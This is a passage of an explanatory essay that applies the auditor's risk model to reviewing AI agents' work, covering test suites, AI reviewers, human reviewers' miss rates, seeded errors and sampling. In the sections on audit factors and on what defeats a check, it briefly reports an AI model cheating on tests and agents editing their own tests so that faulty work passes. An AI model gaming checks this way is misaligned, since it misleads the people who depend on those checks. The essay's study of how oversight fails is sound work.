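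A new team can estimate the failure rate without waiting for a hundred cases by treating a published rate as a small number of its own cases. Suppose a benchmark suggests a 30% failure rate and the team trusts it about as much as ten of its own deliverables. The team then counts the benchmark as three errors in ten. If the next twenty deliverables contain two errors, the estimate becomes five in thirty, or 17%. After another hundred with twelve errors, it is 17 in 130, or 13%, and the benchmark has little effect. When a new model arrives, the team can likewise count the old model's record as ten or twenty cases instead of discarding it. The choice of ten is a judgment, but others can see and dispute it.

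The record can also be biased, and more cases won't correct that. Reviewers record only the errors they find. If they miss a third of them, a recorded rate of 20% means a true rate of 30%. If reviewers read only the deliverables that look risky, they learn little about the rest, so a team also needs to read some chosen at random. If the record begins after the automated tests have run, its error rate already includes control risk, and multiplying it by control risk again would count the tests' protection twice.

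### The factors auditors use

Auditors seldom have error rates for a client. Under ISA 315, the international standard on assessing risk, they consider what makes a misstatement in each item more likely, including complexity, judgment, change and incentives to misstate. All four factors have counterparts in agent work, and they are useful where data on error rates is weakest.

Task length and the size of a change are rough measures of *complexity*. *Judgment* is harder to benchmark because software can't easily score it. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of those evaluations useful. A reviewer with only a coding benchmark to go on should therefore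 assume a higher risk for a deliverable that depends on taste or priorities.

*Change* makes an agent's past error rate a less reliable guide. If an agent has reconciled a bank's statements correctly for a year and the bank switches to a new file format, the reviewer should expect errors even though none have appeared yet. *Incentive* applies less neatly, since an agent has no bonus to protect. But training can reward a model for passing tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating resembles what an auditor would expect from a manager paid on results. Inherent risk is higher where the agent can see or edit the tests that decide whether its work passes.

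These factors don't produce a percentage, but a reviewer can reasonably start from the recorded error rate for the kind of task, adjust it up or down for the factors, and note the reason. If a new file format leads the reviewer to raise inherent risk from 10% to 30%, the next twenty reconciliations will give some indication of whether that was too much.

The UK regulator's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (FRC, 2026) gives a more specific list of what can go wrong. It is for audit firms that build AI tools for their own staff, but most of it applies to other agent work. It separates three risks: the output is deficient, someone misuses a sound output, or the firm's method fails to meet auditing standards even when people use the tool as intended. Only the risk of deficient output corresponds closely to inherent risk.

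The FRC traces deficient output either to the system itself or to what people and databases feed into it. Within the system, a language model can invent, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict itself. Errors can also arise between components that each work properly, for example when an agent repeatedly condenses its instructions to save space and gradually loses their meaning. A reviewer who checks a long task only for a single wrong step could miss this kind of error.

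A reviewer who also ordered the work can do the most about the inputs. The FRC gives the example of someone who asks for a summary of a complex document without further instructions. The tool may shorten every part by a similar amount, although some parts matter far more than others. Methods based on the agent's past would not reveal this risk, because it comes from the request. Rereading the request before opening the deliverable takes a minute, and an ambiguous request is a good reason to assess inherent risk as higher, whether a person or an agent did the work.

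A team still needs a record of how often an agent errs, because the FRC's categories cover only where errors come from. Noting the cause of each error can make that record more useful. If twelve of twenty errors came from vague requests, the team can lower the error rate by writing better requests, without waiting for a better model. Even when the error rate is low, people may still misuse correct output. In another of the FRC's examples, a tool correctly finds and summarises the parts of a contract that concern leases, and the auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contract.

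## Automated checks before human review

Reviewers rarely see an agent's first attempt. A test suite has usually run on a code change before a person reads it, and accounting software may have compared an agent's ledger with the bank statement. Auditors rate control risk, the chance that a material error gets past such checks, as low only after someone has tested the checks.

### The auditor's rule

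Under SAS 145, the US standard on assessing risk, an auditor who doesn't plan to test whether a company's controls work must assess control risk at the maximum. According to Thomson Reuters' *SAS No. 145 special report*, this was already the rule, and SAS 145 added that the risk of material misstatement then equals inherent risk. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 315* (2020) has the same requirement. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains that an auditor in this position assesses the risk as if the company had no controls.

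Suppose 30% of an agent's code changes are materially wrong, and nobody has measured how many of them the test suite stops. With audit risk set at 5% and no credit given to the suite, the reviewer can miss at most 17% of the faulty changes. If the team can show that the suite stops half of the faulty changes, the reviewer can miss up to 33% of the rest.

Frequent failures show that a test suite catches some errors, but not how many it misses, so they aren't a reason to relax the rule. A suite that stops ten faulty changes a week has a control risk of 9% if it misses one other, and 80% if it misses forty others.

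The FRC's *ISA (UK) 330* (2017) requires more persuasive evidence the more an auditor relies on a control. It also requires auditors to test controls when they can't get enough evidence by checking the accounts directly. This happens with some agent work too. If an agent grants refunds and records only the amounts, nobody can tell afterwards whether a refund was justified, so the reviewer has to find out whether the check applied at the time worked.

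### Design and operation

A control can fail because it is badly designed or because it doesn't operate as designed. PCAOB's *AS 2201* has auditors test whether the control would prevent or detect material errors if used as prescribed, and whether people or the software actually apply it that way.

Suppose a company requires a person to approve every refund above 500 euros. If an agent can split a 900-euro refund into two of 450, the design is faulty, even if the software applies the limit reliably. If an engineer switched the limit off during a busy weekend, the design may be fine, but the control didn't operate. For a test suite, the design is faulty if no test covers the discount. If the agent edits the code after the last test run, the fault is in operation, because the tests didn't run on the version the reviewer receives.

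The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control from the weakest evidence to the strongest: asking about it, watching it, inspecting its records and performing it again. An agent's statement that "all tests pass" belongs to the first kind, which the PCAOB doesn't accept as sufficient on its own. The test log is stronger evidence, and rerunning the tests on the final version is stronger still. Rerunning them often takes little time, whereas an auditor may need hours to repeat a clerk's check.

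Rerunning the tests shows that they ran, but not whether they would catch an error. Measuring that requires putting known errors into the code and counting how many the tests miss. In *mutation testing*, software makes these errors, for example by changing "more than 100 euros" to "less than 100 euros". If the tests miss 10 of 20 known errors, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 27% to 73%. If they miss 50 of 100, it is 40% to 60%.

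The PCAOB notes that it takes less evidence to show that a control doesn't work than to show that it does. For example, if a reviewer deletes the line of code that applies a discount and every test still passes, the tests don't check the discount. A control can sometimes fail and still be effective, and an archived PCAOB standard assumes that no control will catch everything.

### What different checks can catch

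| Check | What it can catch | What it often misses | How to measure its miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Results that differ from those the tests expect | Cases with no test, or with a wrong expected result | Add known errors to the code and count those that pass |
| Type check | Data of the wrong kind, such as text in place of a number | A wrong number | Run it on past changes with known errors |
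| Permission limit | Actions the agent isn't allowed to take | Mistakes in allowed actions | Attempt forbidden and harmful actions in a copy of the system |
| Reconciliation total | Missing, duplicated or altered amounts | Errors that cancel out, or amounts in the wrong account | Alter entries in a copy of the ledger |
| Second model as reviewer | Potentially any error visible in the material it receives | Errors that it also makes, among others | Give it a mixture of sound and faulty deliverables |

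A check's miss rate has to cover all the material errors in the claim under review, not just the kind the check catches well. A type checker may catch all text in a price field and still accept a price of 14 euros instead of 40. If most of the agent's errors are wrong prices, control risk for the claim that the prices are correct is close to 100%.

*FinancialAuditBench* includes errors that show what checking totals can and cannot catch. Some agents added details to a table without noticing that the column total would now include them. Recalculating the total from the original records should expose this. Other agents confirmed what customers owed using the client's own report of cash received, when they should have used a bank statement. The two documents may agree, in which case no total would be wrong, but the report is weaker evidence because the client prepared it.

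Limiting an agent's permissions requires knowing which ones it has. *Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the accounting firm BDO, distinguishes agents that come with a company's accounting system from outside agents that use its screens or connect directly to its software. A company's regular reviews of employee access may overlook agents, so BDO advises auditors to check whether those reviews cover them properly. An agent that works through an employee's account may be able to do anything the employee can.

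### From control risk to the error rate

Suppose again that 30 of 100 changes are materially wrong and the tests pass half of them. Then 15% of all changes are wrong and have passed. If the tests also pass all 70 sound changes, the reviewer receives 85 changes, and the share that is wrong is:

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70) = 0.15 / 0.85 = about 18%

The audit formula uses the 15%, but the 18% is the error rate that a reviewer should expect to find in changes that passed. The same calculation for other miss rates, with audit risk at 5%, gives:

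| Control risk | Wrong and passed, out of all changes | Wrong, out of those that passed | Acceptable detection risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 4% | No review needed |
| 25% | 7.5% | 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 15% | 18% | 33% |
| 75% | 22.5% | 24% | 22% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 17% |

Skipping review on the basis of the first row would be risky. Even if the tests miss only 10 of 100 known errors, the true miss rate could be as high as 18%. Multiplying that by 30% gives 5.4%, just over the 5% target.

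Tests also reject some sound changes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from a public pull request can be too strict, because a developer wrote them for one particular solution. These rejections have little effect on the error rate among changes that pass. If the tests reject seven of the 70 sound changes, that rate rises from 18% to 19%.

What happens after a failure matters more, because agents often try again until the tests pass. If the agent properly repairs all 15 of the changes that failed, the reviewer receives 100 changes, of which 15% are still wrong. If five of the repairs pass the tests without fixing the fault, 20% are wrong. In both cases every change has passed its tests, so the results can't help the reviewer choose which changes to read.

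### Code that passed its tests

Code that passes automated tests is often not good enough for its maintainers to accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those 265, after an adjustment for their own inconsistency.

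METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had merged months or years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so the adjustment was large, and a rejection is weak evidence that a particular change was faulty. However, METR found a similar gap when it counted as acceptable any change that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being ready, so minor unfinished work doesn't fully explain the gap.

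Control risk is the share of unacceptable changes that pass the tests. The study instead measures how many passing changes are unacceptable, but METR's figures allow a rough estimate of control risk. Five models each attempted 95 problems, and 265 of the 475 attempts passed the tests. METR assumes that the 210 failures were also unacceptable. In a small check of 27 problems, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. If half of the 265 passing changes were unacceptable, the tests missed about 132 of 342 unacceptable changes, or 39%.

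Many of those changes may not have contained a material error. The maintainers could reject a change because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written. Wordy code is seldom material to a shop that needs correct prices, though it may be to the engineer who has to maintain it. If only a third of the 132 had a material error, and all 210 failures did, the miss rate would be 17%.

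The models had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, which may have made them miss some faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the exact figures are out of date, but they are still good evidence that a clean test result shouldn't count as a finished review.

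### A second model as reviewer

A team can also have another model read the work before a person does. *FinancialAuditBench* tested this on audit workpapers for six invented companies. Agents first completed the workpapers themselves, and a workpaper passed only if it met every applicable criterion, about ten on average. The pass rates below are averages over eleven models with eight attempts each:

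| Workpaper | Estimated time for an auditor | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry completeness | 2–4 hours | 94.5% |
| Accounts payable | 4–6 hours | 68.2% |
| Cash | 3–5 hours | 56.1% |
| Fixed assets | 2–4 hours | 54.2% |
| Debt | 3–5 hours | 52.1% |
| Journal-entry risk testing | 6–10 hours | 16.9% |
| Revenue | 8–12 hours | 7.6% |
| Accounts receivable | 6–10 hours | 4.2% |

Ten models then each reviewed the same 45 completed workpapers, with instructions to correct errors and preserve what was right. Before review, 13 of the 45 passed. After review by Claude Opus 5.5, 28 passed, compared with 15 after review by GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Kimi K3.

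Opus 5.5 fixed a net 15 of the 32 faulty workpapers and left 17, or 53%. The three weakest reviewers left 30, or 94%. These figures are net because review lowered some workpapers' scores, so a model that fixed 17 and spoiled two would get the same result as one that fixed 15 and spoiled none. Each model reviewed each workpaper only once, so small differences between models mean little.

These percentages probably overstate control risk, because one remaining error counts as a complete miss even if the model corrected three others. The criteria also don't separate material errors from minor ones. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a strong model will be good at reviewing.

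The value of a second model also depends on the task. If it corrected half of the faulty workpapers for each task, 48% of all accounts receivable workpapers would still be wrong, compared with only 3% of those on journal-entry completeness. Human reviewers' time would be better spent on accounts receivable.

Some AI reviewers flag problems and leave the correction to someone else. Their *precision* is the share of flagged items that are wrong, and their *recall* is the share of wrong items that they flag. Suppose an AI reviewer reads 100 changes, 30 of which are wrong. It flags 25 changes, and 15 of those are wrong. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/30, or 50%. Control risk is one minus recall, so it is also 50%. Lower precision means people spend more time on false alarms.

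Developers of AI reviewers can measure precision more easily than recall. They can count how often users accept a comment, but to calculate recall they need to know about errors that the product didn't flag. A developer's own figure also depends on the errors it chose for the test. Precision varies with the share of changes that are wrong, even if the product works equally well elsewhere. If only 5 of 100 changes were wrong, the reviewer in the example would flag two or three of them along with about fourteen sound ones, and its precision would fall from 60% to 16%. A team should therefore measure both precision and recall on its own work.

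A human approval doesn't necessarily add a second check. BDO describes how COSO, a committee that publishes guidance on internal control, distinguishes approvals that rely on an AI from those that don't. If an AI matches ledger entries to their documents, a manager who approves the matches by looking only at the AI's output is relying on the AI, while one who repeats the matching and records the result is not. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a code change because the AI reviewer found nothing has added almost no detection of their own. Multiplying the two miss rates as if both had checked the code would understate the chance of missing a defect.

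### What defeats a check

The PCAOB expects automated controls to carry less risk than manual ones, but only if the company controls its computer systems well, including who can change the programs. An agent that can edit its own tests breaks this condition. Suppose the tests would have stopped 15 of the 30 wrong changes, and the agent edits them to let ten of those 15 pass. Control risk rises from 50% to 83%, and 26% of the changes that pass are wrong. The team may still be planning its reviews around a control risk of 50%.

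A team can keep the old tests where the agent can't edit them and run the new code against them. If a test fails there but passes in the agent's version, a person should read what the agent changed in the test. This is a better precaution than treating every edited test as suspicious, since new features need new tests. In a small sample of merged pull requests from May and June 2026, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 40.8% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 17.5% of those from Google's Jules touched tests.

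Protecting the tests doesn't help if the agent wrote them from a misunderstanding. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on goods worth more than 100 euros, but the agent counts the delivery charge toward the 100 euros. It writes a test that passes if an order with 95 euros of goods and 10 euros of delivery gets the discount. The code gives the discount, so the test passes. The formula multiplies inherent risk and control risk, but here one mistake caused both the error and the failure to catch it.

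Mutation testing can hide this problem. Suppose that 10 of the 30 wrong changes come from misunderstandings, and the agent's tests pass all 10. The other 20 are coding slips, of which the tests miss 5. A team that checked the tests with artificial coding errors would estimate a miss rate of 25% and expect 10% of the changes that pass to be wrong. The true miss rate is 50%, and 18% of the changes that pass are wrong. Tests can catch misunderstandings only if the expected results come from somewhere other than the agent. The shop owner could write down three sample orders, with the correct price for each, before the agent starts.

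A miss rate can also go out of date as agents get better at passing tests. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which a change passed without solving the problem. The tests therefore missed a larger share of the faults. A team that switches to a new model should measure the miss rate again, even if its tests haven't changed.

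## How much reviewers miss

When a deliverable passes its automated checks with an error in it, catching the error is up to the reviewer. The reviewer may not examine the faulty item, which is *sampling risk* and depends on how many items are examined. Or the reviewer may examine the item and pass it anyway, which is *nonsampling risk*. Someone who reads every line has no sampling risk but may have a lot of nonsampling risk.

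### Nature, timing and extent

Auditors lower detection risk by changing what kind of evidence they gather (the *nature* of their work), when they gather it (its *timing*) or how much they gather (its *extent*).

Suppose an agent has posted some payments to the wrong suppliers in a ledger of 2,000 entries. Wrong entries look much like right ones, so a reviewer who only reads the ledger notices 40% of the errors. Comparing entries with their invoices would expose 95%. If a comparison takes twice as long as a reading, the reviewer can read all 2,000 entries or compare 1,000 in the same time. Reading catches 40% of the errors, while comparing catches 95% of half of them, or 47.5%. More comparisons would catch more errors, but rereading the ledger would add little because the evidence is in the invoices.

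The timing of a review matters most when an agent takes actions. A reviewer can prevent a loss by checking a refund before the money leaves, but a week later may only be able to record the loss. A review of a draft also doesn't cover anything the agent changes afterwards, just as an auditor who tests a company's records in October still has to cover November and December.

### Experiments with planted errors

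Researchers can measure nonsampling risk by planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, but that the researchers had written themselves. Each person saw ten tables and marked the suggested figure for each as correct or incorrect. The main results cover only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggested figure.

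People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for valid figures. The table and the suggestion were on the same screen, so even the 18% of spelling errors that people missed were due entirely to nonsampling risk. One correct suggestion also required specialist knowledge to recognise, and only 21% of people accepted it.

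The overall miss rate therefore depends on which errors an agent makes. In the spreadsheet test MBABench-2.0, misreadings and poor judgment accounted for 85% of frontier agents' failed attempts. If reviewers caught 31% of errors like those and 82% of the rest, they would miss about 61% overall, so a reviewer who is good at spotting typos may still miss most of an agent's errors. This estimate is rough because the categories don't match exactly and each of the crowdworkers' rates comes from very few tables. An accountant should also do better than a crowdworker on accounting rules.

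A bonus for the most accurate tenth of the crowdworkers made no clear difference to the results. Requiring people to type in the right figure after rejecting a suggestion made them reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. If this is a problem, Beck and colleagues recommend having someone else make the corrections. A team can do that easily when an agent can make them. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

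The experiment had no group working without AI suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the AI label made people less careful. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a more direct test with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it.

Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. The physicians missed false statements about as often as omissions.

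The most encouraging figure is from speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of research on clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of nearly nine-tenths. Checking a note is probably easier for someone who was present when it was dictated, and people who review an agent's work have rarely watched it being done.

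Miss rates for human code reviewers are harder to find. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short Python functions, but the reviewers were AI models. Their detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how recognisable the bug was from the code alone. For example, a function that divides an insurance premium by 365 days looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that the contract counts the actual days in the year. Human reviewers without that knowledge would presumably also miss the bug.

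In the previous section's example, 15% of code changes were wrong and had passed their tests, so the reviewer could miss at most 33% of them to keep the audit risk at 5%. The experts in *EduPanel* missed 56%. At that rate, the audit risk would be 8.4%, even if the reviewer checked every change.

### When errors are rare

These experiments may even overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. More than half of the suggestions that counted in Beck and colleagues' experiment were wrong, as were about a quarter of the ratings in *EduPanel*.

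In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people give up sooner and sooner when they keep correctly finding nothing.

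The effect also appears among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, readers missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. The session also differed from a working day in other ways, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

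Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate slightly, because when each person is more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to catch it, the majority usually misses it too. A team with two reviewers should therefore send a change back if either objects, although this will produce more false alarms.

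Reviewers may be more likely to miss a rare kind of error even when they often see other kinds. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from an airport-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who sees wrong date formats every day might spot the next one immediately but miss a leaked password, if that happens only once a year.

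### Can people correct for it?

The main objection is that many of these misses are slips of the finger. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked twenty people to look for tools among pictures of toys, birds and other objects. Half of them could press a key to change their previous answer:

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
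|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. When they could correct their answers, the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance, though ten people per group is too few to rule out a modest effect. Fleck and Mitroff also point out that their participants answered in under three seconds, while a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They add that a large radiology study by Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* also found none, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

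Later attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments by Wolfe's group in which neither slowing people's responses nor having them search in pairs helped. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also raised false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff reply that people made to respond more slowly may simply have waited before they started looking.

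Reviewing a code change is more like reading a mammogram than like pressing a key every three seconds, so the clinical evidence is probably the better guide. But that evidence is about images, and the size of the effect for code or prose is unknown. An easy precaution is to delay each approval by an hour or so, so that reviewers can withdraw it if they realize they made a slip. The delay doesn't help with errors they never noticed.

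### Better agents and less careful reviewers

If the effect holds for agent work, the reviewer's miss rate rises when a better agent makes fewer errors or a better test suite catches more of them before review. Suppose the share of faulty deliverables that reach the reviewer falls from 10% to 2%, and the miss rate rises from 19% to 31%, as in the table's middle column. Out of 1,000 deliverables, the reviewer used to accept 19 faulty ones and now accepts about 6. The better agent is still worth having, but someone who assumed the miss rate would stay at 19% would have expected about 4.

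The difference matters when the target is strict. If 2% of deliverables are faulty and the acceptable audit risk is 0.5%, the reviewer can miss at most 25% of the errors. A miss rate of 19%, measured when errors were common, would appear to meet that limit, but the true rate of 31% exceeds it. The audit formula multiplies detection risk by the other two risks as if the reviewer's performance didn't depend on them.

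Reviewers may also relax on purpose, and reasonably so. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who wants to minimise total time, including the time that missed errors cost later. The chance of still not having found an error after V minutes of checking is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Another minute is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding an error in it, multiplied by the time that finding the error saves, comes to more than a minute. If an agent's error rate is q, a missed error costs c minutes and a repair costs R, the best checking time is:

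V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Lijo's example has κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, which makes q† about 0.85%. For different agents, the formula gives:

| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% |

In every row, 0.85% of all deliverables are accepted with an error. A better agent saves the reviewer time, but this share doesn't fall until the agent's error rate drops below q†, where checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors quicker to find does lower it, which is the auditor's point about the nature of the evidence. If the agent links each figure to its source and this halves κ, the share roughly halves too.

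The audit risk model requires the reviewer to know the error rate. Lijo told an AI reviewer that drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were. It checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. People may adjust less readily. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, which had no clear effect on how people handled the next seven, though three may be too few to change anyone's mind.

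### Measuring a team's own miss rate

The published rates vary too much for a team to borrow one. A team can't work out its own rate from its approval records either, because they leave out the errors that reviewers missed. Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026), a post by a company that sells risk software, makes the same point and recommends *seeded errors*, which are known errors placed among the items under review. Airports do this routinely. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes software that projects pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, notifies the screener right after a catch that the weapon was fake, and records the result.

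Suppose a team seeds its reviewers' normal work with 40 faulty code changes, and the reviewers approve 12 of them. The measured miss rate is 30%, which is under the 33% limit in the earlier example. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 47%, so the audit risk could be from 2.5% to 7%, and the team can't tell whether it meets its 5% target. With 160 seeded changes and 48 missed, the interval would be about 23% to 38%, which still includes the limit. Forty seeded changes are enough to identify a reviewer who misses most errors, but not to tell whether a miss rate close to the limit is above or below it.

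Seeding too fast could distort the measurement, because reviewers might catch more than they normally do when faulty changes are more common. If reviewers receive sixty changes a week and nine are faulty, adding two seeded changes a week raises the faulty share from 15% to 18%, but it takes twenty weeks to collect 40 seeded changes. Adding ten a week takes four weeks but raises the share to 27%. The team should tell reviewers that seeding takes place, keep a list of the seeded changes, and block them from release even if someone approves them.

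Seeding can also improve the performance it measures. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped them find more of the other Ts. When there were two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that the extra displays showed more often. A team that seeds only wrong prices may therefore improve its reviewers mainly at finding wrong prices. If the team only wants to catch more errors, a second reviewer may work as well as seeding. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

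Reviewers' miss rates can also be estimated from real errors if two people review the same deliverables without seeing each other's notes. Suppose Anna finds 20 errors, Ben finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. Anna missed 6 of Ben's 18, so her miss rate is about 33%, with a confidence interval from 13% to 59%. If she also found about two-thirds of the errors Ben missed, there were about 30 in total, including about four that neither found.

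That last step fails if some errors are hard for everyone. If there were ten more errors that neither reviewer could see, the total would be 40, and Anna would have missed 20, or 50%. The reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an error. In METR's study of code changes, maintainers accepted only 68% of the changes that their own projects had already merged. Someone has to settle each disagreement before counting it as a miss.

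The locations of seeded errors are known, but these errors may be easier to find than real ones. Someone who has to produce many errors quickly will probably change some digits, and Beck and colleagues' participants caught digit errors far more often than conceptual ones. A changed digit may also conflict with the rest of the deliverable, whereas an agent that misunderstood the tax rate will use the wrong rate throughout. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions of information. Litvak notes that nobody knows how his planted errors compare with the errors in real papers.

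The best seeds are probably an agent's own past errors, especially those that a reviewer missed and a user later reported. A team can put the faulty version of an old deliverable back in the queue for a reviewer who hasn't seen it. This still leaves out errors that nobody has found, so the measured miss rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

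## How many items to check

When an agent's work consists of many similar items, such as ledger entries or a weekend's code changes, a reviewer can check some of them and draw a conclusion about the rest. The number to check depends on the acceptable detection risk and on how common errors must be before they matter.

### Finding at least one error

Suppose 5% of an agent's code changes are faulty. A change picked at random has a 95% chance of being sound, and n changes have a 0.95ⁿ chance of all being sound. A reviewer who wants 90% confidence of picking at least one faulty change needs 0.95ⁿ to be at most 10%. Solving for n gives:

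n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − error rate)

Here that is ln 0.10 / ln 0.95 = 44.9, so the reviewer has to check 45 changes. Confidence is one minus detection risk, so a planned detection risk of 12.5% means 87.5% confidence, which requires checking 41 changes.

Bodkin and colleagues give a table of such numbers for comprehension audits, in which an auditor questions the people responsible for AI-written research to see whether they understand it. A piece of work counts as a failure if they can't adequately explain it.

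| Failure rate | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula reproduces every figure. The exact cut-off matters little. At a 25% failure rate, eight audits would give 89.99% confidence, and the required number is nine only because the result is rounded up.

The error rate in the formula is the lowest rate that the reviewer wants to be reasonably sure of noticing, not a forecast. Halving this rate roughly doubles the number of items to check, which is why Bodkin and colleagues consider risk cues important when failures are rare.

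The total number of changes hardly matters if it is large. The reviewer needs to check about 45 whether the agent made 2,000 or 2 million. When the total is small, each sound change the reviewer rules out noticeably raises the chance that the next one is faulty, so fewer checks are needed. If three of the team lead's sixty changes are faulty, checking 32 gives a 90% chance of picking at least one of them.

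The formula is right only if the reviewer recognises every faulty change. If 5% of changes are faulty and the reviewer misses 30% of the faulty ones they read, they will recognise faults in only 3.5% of changes, and they need to check 65 changes for 90% confidence. Bodkin and colleagues also assume that failures are independent, which may not be true for copies of one agent.

### Sampling dollars instead of entries

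Giving every ledger entry the same chance of being picked works badly when some entries are much larger than others. If an agent has recorded a $70,000 invoice that doesn't exist, a reviewer who checks 429 of 2,000 entries at random has only a 21% chance of seeing it.

In *monetary-unit sampling*, each dollar has an equal chance of selection, and the reviewer checks the whole entry that contains the selected dollar. For the $10 million ledger with performance materiality of $70,000, the error rate to rule out is 70,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.7% of the dollars. If the reviewer expects no errors, the same formula gives these samples:

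| Acceptable detection risk | Dollars to select | Interval between them | Time at two minutes per selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 429 | $23,310 | 14 hours |
| 12.5% | 297 | $33,670 | 10 hours |
| 50% | 99 | $101,010 | 3 hours |

The exact answer in the first row is 427. Auditors often round the numerator, ln 0.05, to 3 and divide by the error rate, which gives 429.

To draw the sample, the reviewer lines up all the dollars in the ledger, picks a random starting point within the first $23,310, and then takes every 23,310th dollar from there. A $4,000 entry has a 17% chance of selection, and any entry of $23,310 or more, including the invented invoice, is certain to be selected.

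The table also shows how much review time a good automated check can save. If inherent risk is 20% and the team can show that its check stops half of the errors, the acceptable detection risk is 50% and the review takes about three hours. Without that evidence, the acceptable detection risk is 25% and the reviewer needs 198 selections, which take nearly seven hours.

Election auditors use the same arithmetic. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) gives a formula of this form, with the winning margin in place of performance materiality. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes the general idea as sampling in proportion to the largest error an item could contain. In a financial audit, that maximum is the item's recorded value. For agent work without monetary amounts, another measure may work, such as the number of people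 who receive a message. If an agent has sent 300 messages, one of them to 40,000 customers, a reviewer who samples by recipient instead of by message will almost certainly read that one.

Selecting items by recorded value is a poor way to find amounts that are too low. An entry of $400 that should be $40,000 has less than a 2% chance of selection, and a missing entry has none. To find these errors, the reviewer has to start from another source, such as the suppliers' invoices, and check that each one reached the ledger.

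### When the sample contains an error

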